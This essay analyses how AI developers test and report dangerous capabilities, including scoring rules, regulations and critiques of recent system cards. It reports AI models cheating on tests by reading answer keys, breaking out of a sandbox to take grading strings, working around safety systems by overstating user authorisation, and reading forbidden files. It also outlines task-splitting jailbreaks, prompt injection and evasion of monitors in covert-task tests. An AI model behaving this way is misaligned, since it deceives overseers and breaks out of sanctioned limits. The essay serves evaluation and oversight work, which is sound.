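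The testers also need to define cheating. CAISI has AI reviewers search its transcripts. It gives them a list of known cheating methods for each test, examples of what does and doesn't count, and a category for anything else. The reviewers can also flag solutions the test's designers didn't intend. In a hacking test, an unintended solution isn't always cheating, because a real attacker would use a weakness the designers overlooked. The developer therefore counts a route as cheating only if it exists because this is a test, such as an answer key left on the disk. Someone who doesn't know the overall score reviews the flagged attempts and decides whether the equipment caused each crash.

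### Six networks that never start

In the final test with safeguards off, six of the 60 practice networks crash on the first attempt and all three retries. The model scores 39% on the other 54. Without a rule for missing tasks, the developer could handle them in several ways.

| Treatment of the six tasks | Score | Upper end of the 95% interval | Against the 50% line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 35% | 47% | below |
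| Leave out | 39% | 52% | above |
| Count as solved | 45% | 58% | above |

Counting the crashes as failures would make the model look safe. Under the plan, the tasks count as solved until the engineers repair them, so the developer can't gain from leaving them broken. The engineers fix the networks in two days, and the model solves two of the six within five attempts. Its score is now 38% and the upper end of the interval is 51%, so the developer needs the result with safeguards on before it can release the model.

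This rule would be unreasonable if half the networks crashed, since the model would then fail mainly because of bad equipment. In that case the developer should admit that the test didn't work and repeat it.

### A model that finds the answer key

Now suppose every network runs, but the reviewers flag dozens of attempts. If flagged attempts count as failures, the model scores 34%, with an interval that reaches 46%. If they count as successes, it scores 44%, with an interval that reaches 57%. Whether the model counts as dangerous would therefore depend on the scoring rule, much as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

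In most of the flagged attempts, the model read an answer key that the testers had left on the disk. Reading the key is little evidence of hacking ability, but counting those attempts as failures isn't quite fair, because the model might have broken in properly without it. The testers delete the key and repeat the affected tasks, as planned. The model scores 36%, with an interval reaching up to 48%, and stays below the line.

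In two other attempts, the model broke out of the practice network and took the string from the grading software. The plan counts these as cheating too, and repeating the tasks removes them from the score. The developer should still report them prominently, because the score is incomplete without them. Breaking out of a secured computer is good evidence of the ability the test was meant to detect.

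### A stronger prompt after the lock

In the last case, nothing goes wrong with the test. The model scores 31%, the upper end of the interval is 43%, and the developer prepares to release the model. A few days later, an engineer writes a prompt that raises the score on the tuning tasks from 33% to 52%.

Under the rule for late discoveries, the developer keeps 31% as the planned result, runs the new prompt once on the final tasks, and publishes both scores with an explanation. The developer tests the prompt even though the engineer found it after the lock, because attackers may well find something similar, and keeps the old result so that readers know what the planned search found. The new prompt scores 47%, and the interval reaches 60%, so the developer has to show that the safeguards hold before releasing the model.

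The rule works in only one direction. If the engineer had instead argued that several tasks were unrealistically easy, the developer could publish the argument and change the tasks in the next version of the plan, but it couldn't use a lower score for this release. Clinical trials have a similar rule for unexpected side effects.

A one-way rule gives managers a reason to discourage engineers from looking for better prompts after the lock. The plan reduces this problem by setting a minimum search effort in advance, and outside testers can keep searching without the same pressure. A prompt found after the lock may also work just as well on older models, so the developer should run it on both the new model and the last one before concluding that the new one is more dangerous.

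## What codes, laws and reporting standards require

A developer who filed the plan described above would do more than the main European and American rules require. The strictest of these is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws. NIST AI 800-2 is a draft guide to benchmark testing, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Developers also make promises in their own *safety frameworks*, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models.

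| | Must elicitation match a stated attacker? | Must the developer disclose the number of attempts? | Must it disclose settings it dropped? | Must it fix a plan in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, but the developer describes the attacker | Not by name, though the regulator can ask | To the regulator, if the results are relevant | Thresholds only |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | No | Only a general framework |
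| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | No, voluntary | No, voluntary | No, voluntary | No, voluntary |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | No, but the report describes both | Only for full credit | Major variations only | No, but for full credit it says whether it did |
| Developers' frameworks (2025) | In general terms | No | No | Thresholds only |

### Matching the attacker under the EU Code

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to the most advanced models, which the EU considers capable of large-scale harm. Its appendix on evaluations requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Developers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenarios they are testing for, and give the model tools and scaffolding similar to what it is likely to have in real products.

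The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of such models accept, and "state of the art" as going beyond that. A developer held to the "state of the art" standard therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors' tests are just as weak. The appendix mentions fine-tuning, prompts, tools and computing budgets as examples but sets no minimum for any of them.

The weakness is that developers write the attack scenarios themselves, so a developer that imagines an unskilled attacker can match that attacker's abilities with little effort. The Code is much more specific about people who might steal a model, describing outside groups comparable to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar description of people who might misuse a model would make it easier to check whether the testers had tried hard enough.

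Outsiders can still compare reports with the appendix. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses it to assess what eight companies disclose, including some that haven't signed the Code.

Under the Code, testers also need enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineers to find bugs or refusals that lower the scores. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations and says outside evaluators should also get adequate time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and AISI, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after the Code came out.

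### What the regulator sees

When a developer releases a model, it must give the EU's AI Office a report containing "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". In the report, the developer must also explain how it ran and scored each evaluation and how it elicited the model's abilities, and compare scores across model versions and settings.

The Code doesn't mention the number of attempts, but it would be hard to explain how an evaluation worked without giving it. It is less clear whether developers must report settings they dropped. A developer could argue that the score from a poor prompt isn't relevant to the risk. That argument fails if the dropped setting scored higher than the reported one, particularly since Samwald and colleagues ask readers to interpret every rule in light of the Code's aim of assessing and reducing risk.

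Developers also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops them from choosing the most reassuring transcripts, but if 2% of attempts contain something alarming, five samples have only about a 10% chance of including one. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring developers to add any transcript that materially affects their understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples.

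Developers have to give the public only a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. The AI Office could therefore know that a headline score was the best of thirty runs while customers and researchers do not.

### Dated thresholds, but no dated test plan

The Code comes closest to preregistration in its rules on thresholds. Developers define measurable levels of risk in their frameworks, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They finalise the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office access within five business days. If they change it later, they have to record the date and the reason.

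The AI Office holds dated copies of the thresholds, much as a clinical trial registry holds dated records of planned outcomes. A developer can still raise a threshold after seeing a score if it explains the change. It also doesn't have to choose its prompt, number of attempts or scoring rule before testing. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation but doesn't specify its size.

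A developer can also skip outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. As in a non-inferiority trial, a broken tool could help the new model pass, here by lowering its score. Samwald and colleagues require state-of-the-art testing for these comparisons and a margin for measurement error, but not a positive control.

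### Enforcement since August 2026

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta isn't listed. Companies that don't sign still have to show that they comply with the AI Act in some other way.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the Act on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that developers of the most advanced models received extra questions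 about their duties under Article 55, which the Safety and Security chapter covers.

These powers could fill some of the gaps in the Code. Developers have to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, "including their results and strategies", for at least ten years after release and hand it over on request. The AI Office could use such a request to ask how many attempts a developer made and which settings it dropped, so developers that expect the question have a reason to keep complete logs.

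### State laws that enforce a developer's own promises

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law lets them choose their test methods. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

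This gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that promises ten attempts per task and makes only five has broken its promise, but five attempts would probably satisfy a promise of "appropriate" testing. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Presenting the lowest result from twenty runs as typical might violate that ban, though a court would have to decide.

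New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, but they can decide how many attempts to make and whether to register a plan.

### What developers promise about elicitation

The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all contained promises about elicitation. OpenAI aimed to approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could get out of the model, and planned to use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Anthropic promised to test models without safety training and to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Google DeepMind made a looser promise, which was only to seek to equip the model with suitable scaffolding and other aids.

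OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises resemble the EU's rule about matching misuse actors. But none of the three companies committed to a token budget, a number of attempts or a minimum search effort, so outsiders would find it hard to show that a company had broken its promise.

The companies' promises about publication are just as loose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* quotes OpenAI's promise to publish "the scope of testing performed" and Anthropic's promise to publish "key information related to the evaluation and deployment of our models". Either company could keep its promise without disclosing how many settings it tried.

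Stelling's team at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 17% for risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, and 21% for risk treatment, which includes comparing test results with those thresholds. The team found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and that some had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

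The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the nuclear and aviation industries have had decades to develop their rules. The scores also measure only what companies write down, and a company may test much more thoroughly than it promises. But inexperience doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

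### NIST's draft guide

The US government's guidance is more technical but has no legal force. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, then analysing and reporting the results. A tester could follow these steps without recording when they wrote their plan or showing it to anyone.

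NIST's draft guide is voluntary, so even a final version wouldn't require developers to disclose anything. It covers only automated benchmarks, although NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. The guide could still gain influence through SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks. NIST asked commenters which of the guide's practices are established and which are emerging, so it may be too early to turn them into rules.

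### What STREAM asks for

STREAM's 28 criteria cover what a developer discloses about a test. A report usually earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for giving more detail. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford helped write STREAM after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere.

To meet the minimum on elicitation, a report has to state:

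- which versions of the model the evaluators tested, and whether any was identical to the released one
- which safeguards were on, and whether the evaluators tried to get past them
- how they prompted the model and generated its answers
- whether they gave it tools or a scaffold, and whether they fine-tuned it

For full credit, the report must also describe how the evaluators developed their prompts, how much time or how many tokens they allowed, and how much randomness they used.

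*STREAM (ChemBio)* justifies these requirements by citing research in which a single technique, such as giving a model tools, raised scores enough to rival those of much larger models. Outsiders also need enough detail to judge the testers' effort, and a mention of "custom fine-tuning" is of little use without the data and method. The minimum requirements should also include the token budget, because scores on some tests rose by more than ten percentage points when AISI raised it.

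The standard is weaker on the number of attempts. To meet the minimum, a developer must report a margin of error. It must give the number of runs only to earn full credit, and even then it need count only those "included for the statistics reported". A developer that made 20 runs and reported results from only one could therefore truthfully give the number as one.

Evaluators also have to report results under major variations, such as different tools or safeguards, or state that they tested none. This requirement is partly meant to discourage cherry-picking, but twenty versions of the same prompt might not count as a major variation.

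According to STREAM, the mean and maximum are likely to be the most informative scores in most cases, because even one dangerous answer could do serious harm. One of its examples shows why a maximum needs careful interpretation. An invented model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and scores 68.8% in its best run, which used a more academic framing. If the runs had differed only by luck, the best of ten would typically reach about 60%, and would reach 68.8% only about 4% of the time. The framing therefore probably helped. Evaluators could find out how much by running it again, but the standard doesn't call for this.

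A report can also earn full marks for a bad test, because the standard rates only how well the report describes it. The standard leaves readers to judge the test itself, which is reasonable because they need a description to do so. As with test plans, developers can share hazardous details privately, provided the independent body that receives them vouches for them in the report.

To earn full credit on planning, a report must state whether the evaluators set their danger thresholds before or after the test, and whether they registered in advance how they would interpret the results. A developer can apparently earn that credit by admitting that it registered nothing. PREP-Eval and the International Network's guide call for more, but the admission takes little effort to write and lets readers see how much freedom the developer had after seeing the scores.

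## What recent system cards report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives enough detail about some of the cyber tests for readers to work out alternative scores. For other tests, including three that Anthropic uses to judge biological risk, the card doesn't give the number of attempts the model made.

| Test | Task | Attempts | Main score | Limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
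| ExploitBench | Attack 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 10 per flaw, half with reminders to keep trying | Average progress, and number of complete attacks | 300 turns |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known browser crashes into working attacks | 5 per crash category | Share of attempts that succeed | Not stated |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find and exploit flaws through about 830 entry points in open-source software | Not stated | Number of top grades, and share of attempts with any progress | Not stated |
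| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into working attacks | Not stated | Number of successes | 2 hours and 6 hours |
| Long virology tasks | Two multi-step planning tasks | Not stated | Score from 0 to 1 | Not stated |
| Virology quiz | Answer questions that include images | Not stated | Average over attempts | Not stated |
| DNA screening | Design fragments that evade safety checks, for ten viruses | Not stated | Viruses for which a design met all five criteria | Not stated |

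Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards for fuller descriptions of the three biology tests. It ran all the cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off, because that best shows what the underlying model can do. It gives no cyber capability scores for Fable 5.1, whose safeguards send cyber requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### What the cyber scores leave open

ExploitBench awards up to 16 "flags" for progress towards taking control of the browser engine. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags without intervention. In a second set of attempts, the test software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped before completing an attack, and the average rose to 12.61. A real attacker could easily do the same, so the second figure is the better estimate of the danger.

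Anthropic also combines the two sets and reports 222 complete attacks in 410 attempts, or 54%. Readers can't tell from this how many of the 41 flaws the model could exploit in ten tries. It may have succeeded every time on 22 flaws and twice on another, for a pass@10 of 56%, or it may have succeeded at least once on all 41. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker who needs one working exploit. Anthropic could show which is closer to the truth by publishing the number of successes for each flaw.

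The Firefox results are much less ambiguous. Mythos 5.1 built a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), compared with 221 for Claude Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. Because Mythos 5.1 failed five times, it must have succeeded on all five attempts in at least 45 of the 50 crash categories. Opus 5, with 131 successes, could have succeeded at least once in anywhere from 27 to 50 categories.

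In the Firefox test, each attempt starts from one crash category, but the model looks through the available crashes and picks one to develop. Attempts that start from different categories could therefore exploit the same easy flaw. If most of them did, the 250 attempts would be more like many tries at a few tasks, and the 98% would be weak evidence about other flaws.

On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5.1 earned the top grade on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on four. Anthropic calls this a step up from both older models. The lead over Opus 5 is too large to be luck. The lead over Mythos 5 is less certain, even if Mythos 5.1 succeeded on the same 13 targets as Mythos 5 and on four more. Assuming one attempt per target, if two equally good models differed on four targets, the newer one would succeed on all four about 6% of the time by chance. The Firefox results make a real improvement likely, but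 OSS-Fuzz adds little evidence for it.

ExploitGym counts a break-in only if the model used the flaw it was given, and models sometimes use a different one. This rule makes sense for measuring one specific skill, but it understates the danger because an attacker could use any flaw that worked. The model that took the test also judges whether it used the intended flaw, so when a new model scores higher than an old one, part of the gain could come from more lenient judging. Using the same judge for every model would rule that out.

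Anthropic reports ExploitGym results under both a two-hour and a six-hour limit, which lets readers see how much extra time helps. None of the other cyber tests in the card has results for two budgets.

### Eleven breaks or none

To test Fable 5.1's safeguards, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming company, which spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to help reproduce known attacks. The number of successes depends on how a success is defined.

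| What counts as a success | Number |
|---|---|
| Any break the testers reported | 11 |
| Any break except one that Anthropic's policy allows outright | 10 |
| A working attack, built with help from a weaker model | 4 |
| A working attack built by Fable 5.1 alone | 0 |

In the ten remaining cases, the testers split the job into harmless-looking requests, such as to fix a flaw or explain how that type of flaw works. They never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. In four cases they produced a working attack, but only after a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

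Anthropic emphasises the zero. It argues that its policy allows each request, that the methods took a lot of manual work and applied only to particular tasks, and that weaker models could probably have done about as well unaided. The last point matters most, because real attackers can also use two models. The right count is zero if the weaker model could have built all four attacks without Fable 5.1, and four if it needed Fable 5.1's help. Anthropic states its claim about weaker models as an expectation and reports no test of it, although giving the weaker model the same four tasks would take little effort.

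A second company, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. If each prompt were an independent attempt, the rule of three would put the chance of success per prompt below about 0.05%. But the prompts came from one team with one set of ideas, so the result can't rule out that a different team would succeed.

A third, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to seek useful answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve good or bad purposes. It succeeded on none of the harmful questions and two of the mixed-purpose ones, for attack success rates of 0% and 2%, or 1% overall. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts (N) the attacker made at each question, and two successes would be more worrying if N were three than if it were 300.

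Anthropic's own automated attacker has a clearer budget of 400 calls to the model, and all the calls it makes toward a goal count as one attempt. It is told when a safeguard has blocked it and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Anthropic ran the evaluation eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

Anthropic had also changed this test since its last report. It removed two tasks that broke under stricter security, added seven new ones, and switched to a newer model for detecting cheating. Anthropic lists these changes and ran the updated test on Fable 5.1 and three older models. This is the best disclosure of its kind in the card, because readers can compare the four models without wondering whether the new tasks are easier.

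### Which snapshot took the biology tests

The card gives two accounts of which snapshot was used for the biology tests. Anthropic says in section 2.1.2 that all of them used the final snapshot, but in section 2.2.1 that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only one. The red-teamers also generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

The second account is much more likely to be right, since it is specific and gives a reason (refusals had lowered the scores). The first may just be a stock sentence, since an almost identical one opens the card's harmlessness chapter. The 1 September edition has no changelog and corrects neither statement.

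Anthropic does correct its cards. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card in June, it added a changelog because it had labelled some charts "Mythos" instead of "Fable" and named the wrong effort level (a setting for how much the model thinks before answering) for the model's best result on one benchmark. A similar note could fix the September card in two lines.

Using the older snapshot was defensible. A helpful-only model is the right choice for a test that refusals would spoil, and Anthropic calls the snapshot the red-teamers used "earlier (but representative)". But readers can't check whether it was representative, because the phrase "several scores" leaves unclear which of the biology scores came from which version. Running the virology quiz on both snapshots would give some idea of how representative the earlier one was.

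The lower biological threshold covers serious help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic already treats the model as having crossed this threshold and applies the matching safeguards, so a slightly higher score would not change the decision.

For the higher threshold, which concerns scarce, world-class expertise, the automated tests ran on the final version, but much of the human evidence came from the earlier one. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of this threshold because of weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, overconfidence and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Elsewhere, Anthropic notes that some of these faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version the red-teamers used.

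If so, the red-teamers may have seen a model with worse judgement than the one Anthropic released, and Anthropic relied partly on the tested model's faults to call the released model safe enough. Anthropic saw some of the same problems in the released version, so the conclusion probably holds. The conclusion would be stronger if a few of the experts had repeated their sessions with a helpful-only version of the final snapshot.

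### A virology quiz that changed the order

Anthropic made a routine update to the virology quiz so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. The update reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

| Version of the quiz | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.59 | 0.56 | Not reported |
| Updated | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Anthropic considers the two versions equivalent and doesn't think the deviations represent meaningful differences in the abilities relevant to the lower threshold. It is right about that threshold, because under either version all the models score more than twice 0.221, the human expert average and the score Anthropic treats as notable.

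The two versions also give fairly similar scores on average, since one model lost four points and the other gained three, but their individual scores aren't interchangeable. Comparing Mythos 5.1's 0.58 from the new card with the scores in older cards would suggest that it beats Mythos 5 and loses to Opus 5. With the updated scores, it loses to Mythos 5 and beats Opus 5.

This could matter under the EU Code's exemption from outside testing, which depends partly on a new model scoring no higher than an earlier one. On this quiz, Mythos 5.1 scores lower than Mythos 5 when both take the updated version, but higher than Mythos 5's old score. Anthropic avoided the problem by rerunning the older models and publishing both sets of results. It would be hard to detect if a developer published only the set that favored it.

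On the DNA screening test, Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one of ten viruses, and did so only once. Anthropic's lowest level of concern requires success on all ten, so the model fell far short of it. Anthropic plans to drop the test from future cards because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work. The automatic grader may reject some valid designs and pass some useless ones.

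Announcing the decision to drop the test, along with one last set of results, is much better than dropping it without notice. Running it until a replacement exists would be better still, because a jump in its results from one virus to nine would be worth knowing about even though the test is flawed.

### Small panels and a moving baseline

Assessments of the higher biological threshold rely heavily on human judgement. Anthropic asked experts to rate how much the model helped them from 0 to 4, using definitions set in advance, where 4 means the kind of insight only a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, and another gave it 0.

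For those three chemists, the average is 2 and the median is 3. Anthropic bases its main conclusion on the highest score instead, reporting that no expert has yet rated any model at the level of a world-leading expert. This is sensible for a danger test, because one specialist getting extraordinary help would be a serious warning even if everyone else got none. But the maximum depends on how many experts take part and how well they use the model. An expert who gave the model a 0 may have been a strict judge, or may have been bad at getting useful answers out of it.

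In another exercise, five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. Anthropic agrees with the exercise's organisers that the model largely made up for the general microbiologists' lack of expertise.

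Five teams are too few to show much either way. Even if the two specialist teams had come first and second, that would happen by chance one time in ten. As in a non-inferiority trial, a small or noisy study makes the groups look alike. Here that error would exaggerate the danger, because the model would seem to have closed a gap that it hadn't, so the conclusion is at least cautious.

The November card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes at some length, describes larger exercises. Of 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in a scenario about rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

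Participants also had significant trouble with the products and tools around the model. Anthropic notes that these problems don't necessarily reflect the model's ability. The feasibility score of 3 may therefore be too low, because a well-funded group with months to prepare would fix its tools. Mowshowitz isn't convinced that this method would catch a dangerous model in advance.

Mowshowitz also complains that "the frog continues to boil". Anthropic often describes a new model by comparing it with the last one. It found modest gains for Mythos 5.1 over Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Three weeks later, it found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. Mowshowitz describes the results for Mythos 5.2, which followed seven weeks after that, as a modest improvement all around.

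Suppose each release adds three points to a score and a developer treats anything under five points as a minor change. Each release would count as minor, but after five releases the score would be 15 points higher. Drug researchers call this problem "biocreep". If each new drug is tested only against the one before, a series of drugs can drift a long way from the original, so researchers compare new drugs with a fixed standard. Anthropic has fixed standards for some biology tests, such as the 0.80 on the long virology tasks, but it hasn't attached a number to the higher threshold.

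### When the middle and the top of a range disagree

Anthropic does attach a number to one of its other thresholds, which concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's own AI progress. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 hadn't crossed this threshold because the company saw no sustained doubling and judged that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

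Mowshowitz disagrees about Mythos 5.2. He points to METR's estimate, published a few days earlier, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially by as much as 3. The central estimate is just below the threshold of 2, and the upper end is well above it. The rule doesn't specify which figure to compare with the threshold, so it can't settle the disagreement. If the threshold exists to catch danger early, the upper end is the better choice, for the same reason that cautious testers use the top of a confidence interval.

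METR also assessed Mythos 5.1 for the September card. The model did unusually well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but scored below expert level on two tests that need more judgement. METR thought it plausible that the models' training had targeted tasks similar to the contest, and gave more weight to the other two tests because it expects real research to depend more on judgement. It therefore concluded that the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR based some of its confidence on a source it couldn't disclose, so outsiders can check only part of its reasoning. It also said it hadn't set out to verify whether the model crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

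LinuxArena, a test of covert behaviour, produced another split result. In this test, a model tries to complete a hidden harmful task alongside its normal work without a monitoring system noticing. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, using an equivalent process to find each model's best prompt.

| Model | Monitor | Undetected successes, thinking off | Undetected successes, thinking on |
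|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 15% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | 22% | 13.9% |

Mythos 5.1 is harder to catch than Mythos Preview if it can't think before acting, and slightly easier to catch if it can. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 isn't significantly more capable of undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview was when Anthropic deployed it.

Pairing each model with the monitor of its day is reasonable, because the question is whether oversight is keeping up. Putting equal effort into both models' prompts is also good practice. The choice between 22% and 13.9% depends on how people use the model. Customers can use Fable 5.1 only with thinking on, so 13.9% is the better figure for them. But the risk also includes Anthropic's internal use, and 22% applies if staff ever run the model with thinking off.

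### The least safe model, or nearly the safest

Anthropic's test of plainly harmful requests shows how much one setting can change a comparison. Anthropic asked models for forbidden help in seven languages and counted how often they gave a harmless answer. It first ran the test through the API, the interface for software developers, without adding its own instructions, then repeated it with the instructions that its consumer chat service adds to each conversation.

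| Model | Harmless answers, API | Harmless answers, chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not available there |

Fable 5.1 ranks last of five models on the API, with a failure rate of 5.33%. On the chat service, its failure rate is 0.47%, about one-eleventh of the API rate, and it ranks second of four, 0.01 points behind the leader.

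Someone with bad intentions would choose the API, so the first column is the better guide to misuse, while the second shows what most users see. Neither includes the extra safeguards that Anthropic runs in production. Anthropic notes that its grading is deliberately strict. Many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail about making it safer.

In the same table, Anthropic combines results with thinking on and off for models that let customers choose, but Fable 5.1 always has thinking on, so some of the comparisons are between one setting and a mixture of two. The margin of error for Fable 5.1 on the API is 0.73 points, compared with 0.21 for Fable 5. If Anthropic calculated both in the same way, the Fable 5.1 score is based on about a seventh as many answers. Even so, chance would not easily explain the gap of more than two points.

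### Prompt injection and persistent attackers

The hidden-instruction attacks on agents described earlier are usually called prompt injections. A developer can report either their average success rate or the chance that at least one of many succeeds.

The average success rate is useful for predicting the results of a mass attack. If the average is 0.4%, an attacker who sends the same poisoned email to 10,000 people succeeds about 40 times. But an attacker may also target one company's agent repeatedly with different emails, and for that company the right measure is the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. A developer that makes several attempts at each scenario can report both measures from the same logs.

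The unit of counting matters just as much, because a low success rate reported without its unit could describe a nearly solved problem or a serious one. Suppose testers make 100 attempts in each of 100 scenarios, and 40 of the 10,000 attempts succeed. The success rate is 0.4% of attempts, but the attacker could have succeeded in anywhere from 1% of scenarios, if all 40 successes were in the same one, to 40%, if each was in a different one.

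Anthropic's recent summaries of prompt injection results mostly compare models. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark, while its results on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of two earlier models. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic then found Opus 5.5 similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reported, but more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A model can be the best so far and still fail often, so customers who want to know whether an agent can safely read their email need the failure rate for that use, along with the number of attempts.

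### Fewer warnings from a model that is harder to watch

In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that it simulated more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and had a monitoring system flag signs that Astra was acting against its instructions or users' interests. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

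The test was large enough that luck probably doesn't explain the difference, unless serious flags were very rare. But OpenAI also reports that Astra's "monitorability" is lower than Sol's, meaning its misbehaviour is harder to detect by watching what it thinks and does. If a monitor catches 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of another's, the second model will get half as many flags even if it behaves just as badly.

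OpenAI's figures don't show that a drop in monitorability halved the number of flags, and any drop may be too small to have done so. As a positive control, OpenAI could plant the same known misbehaviour in tasks done by each model and measure how much of it the monitor catches. Dividing each model's flags by the monitor's detection rate for that model would give a fairer comparison.

OpenAI says its alignment results are also limited because a model may recognise that it is being evaluated. It has extended misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. This should eventually provide evidence from real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, although a weak monitor would miss the same things there as in tests.

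While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety systems, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean up to 1,000 cases in ten million.

During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its restricted environment and read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity but reported it even though it fell outside the planned measurements. Drug companies similarly have to report unexpected side effects.

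### Product scores for the newest models

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also one model with two sets of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The product page for Fable 5.2 lists scores on 14 benchmarks, which should be read with the notes below them. Eleven of the benchmarks include scores for at least one rival company's model.

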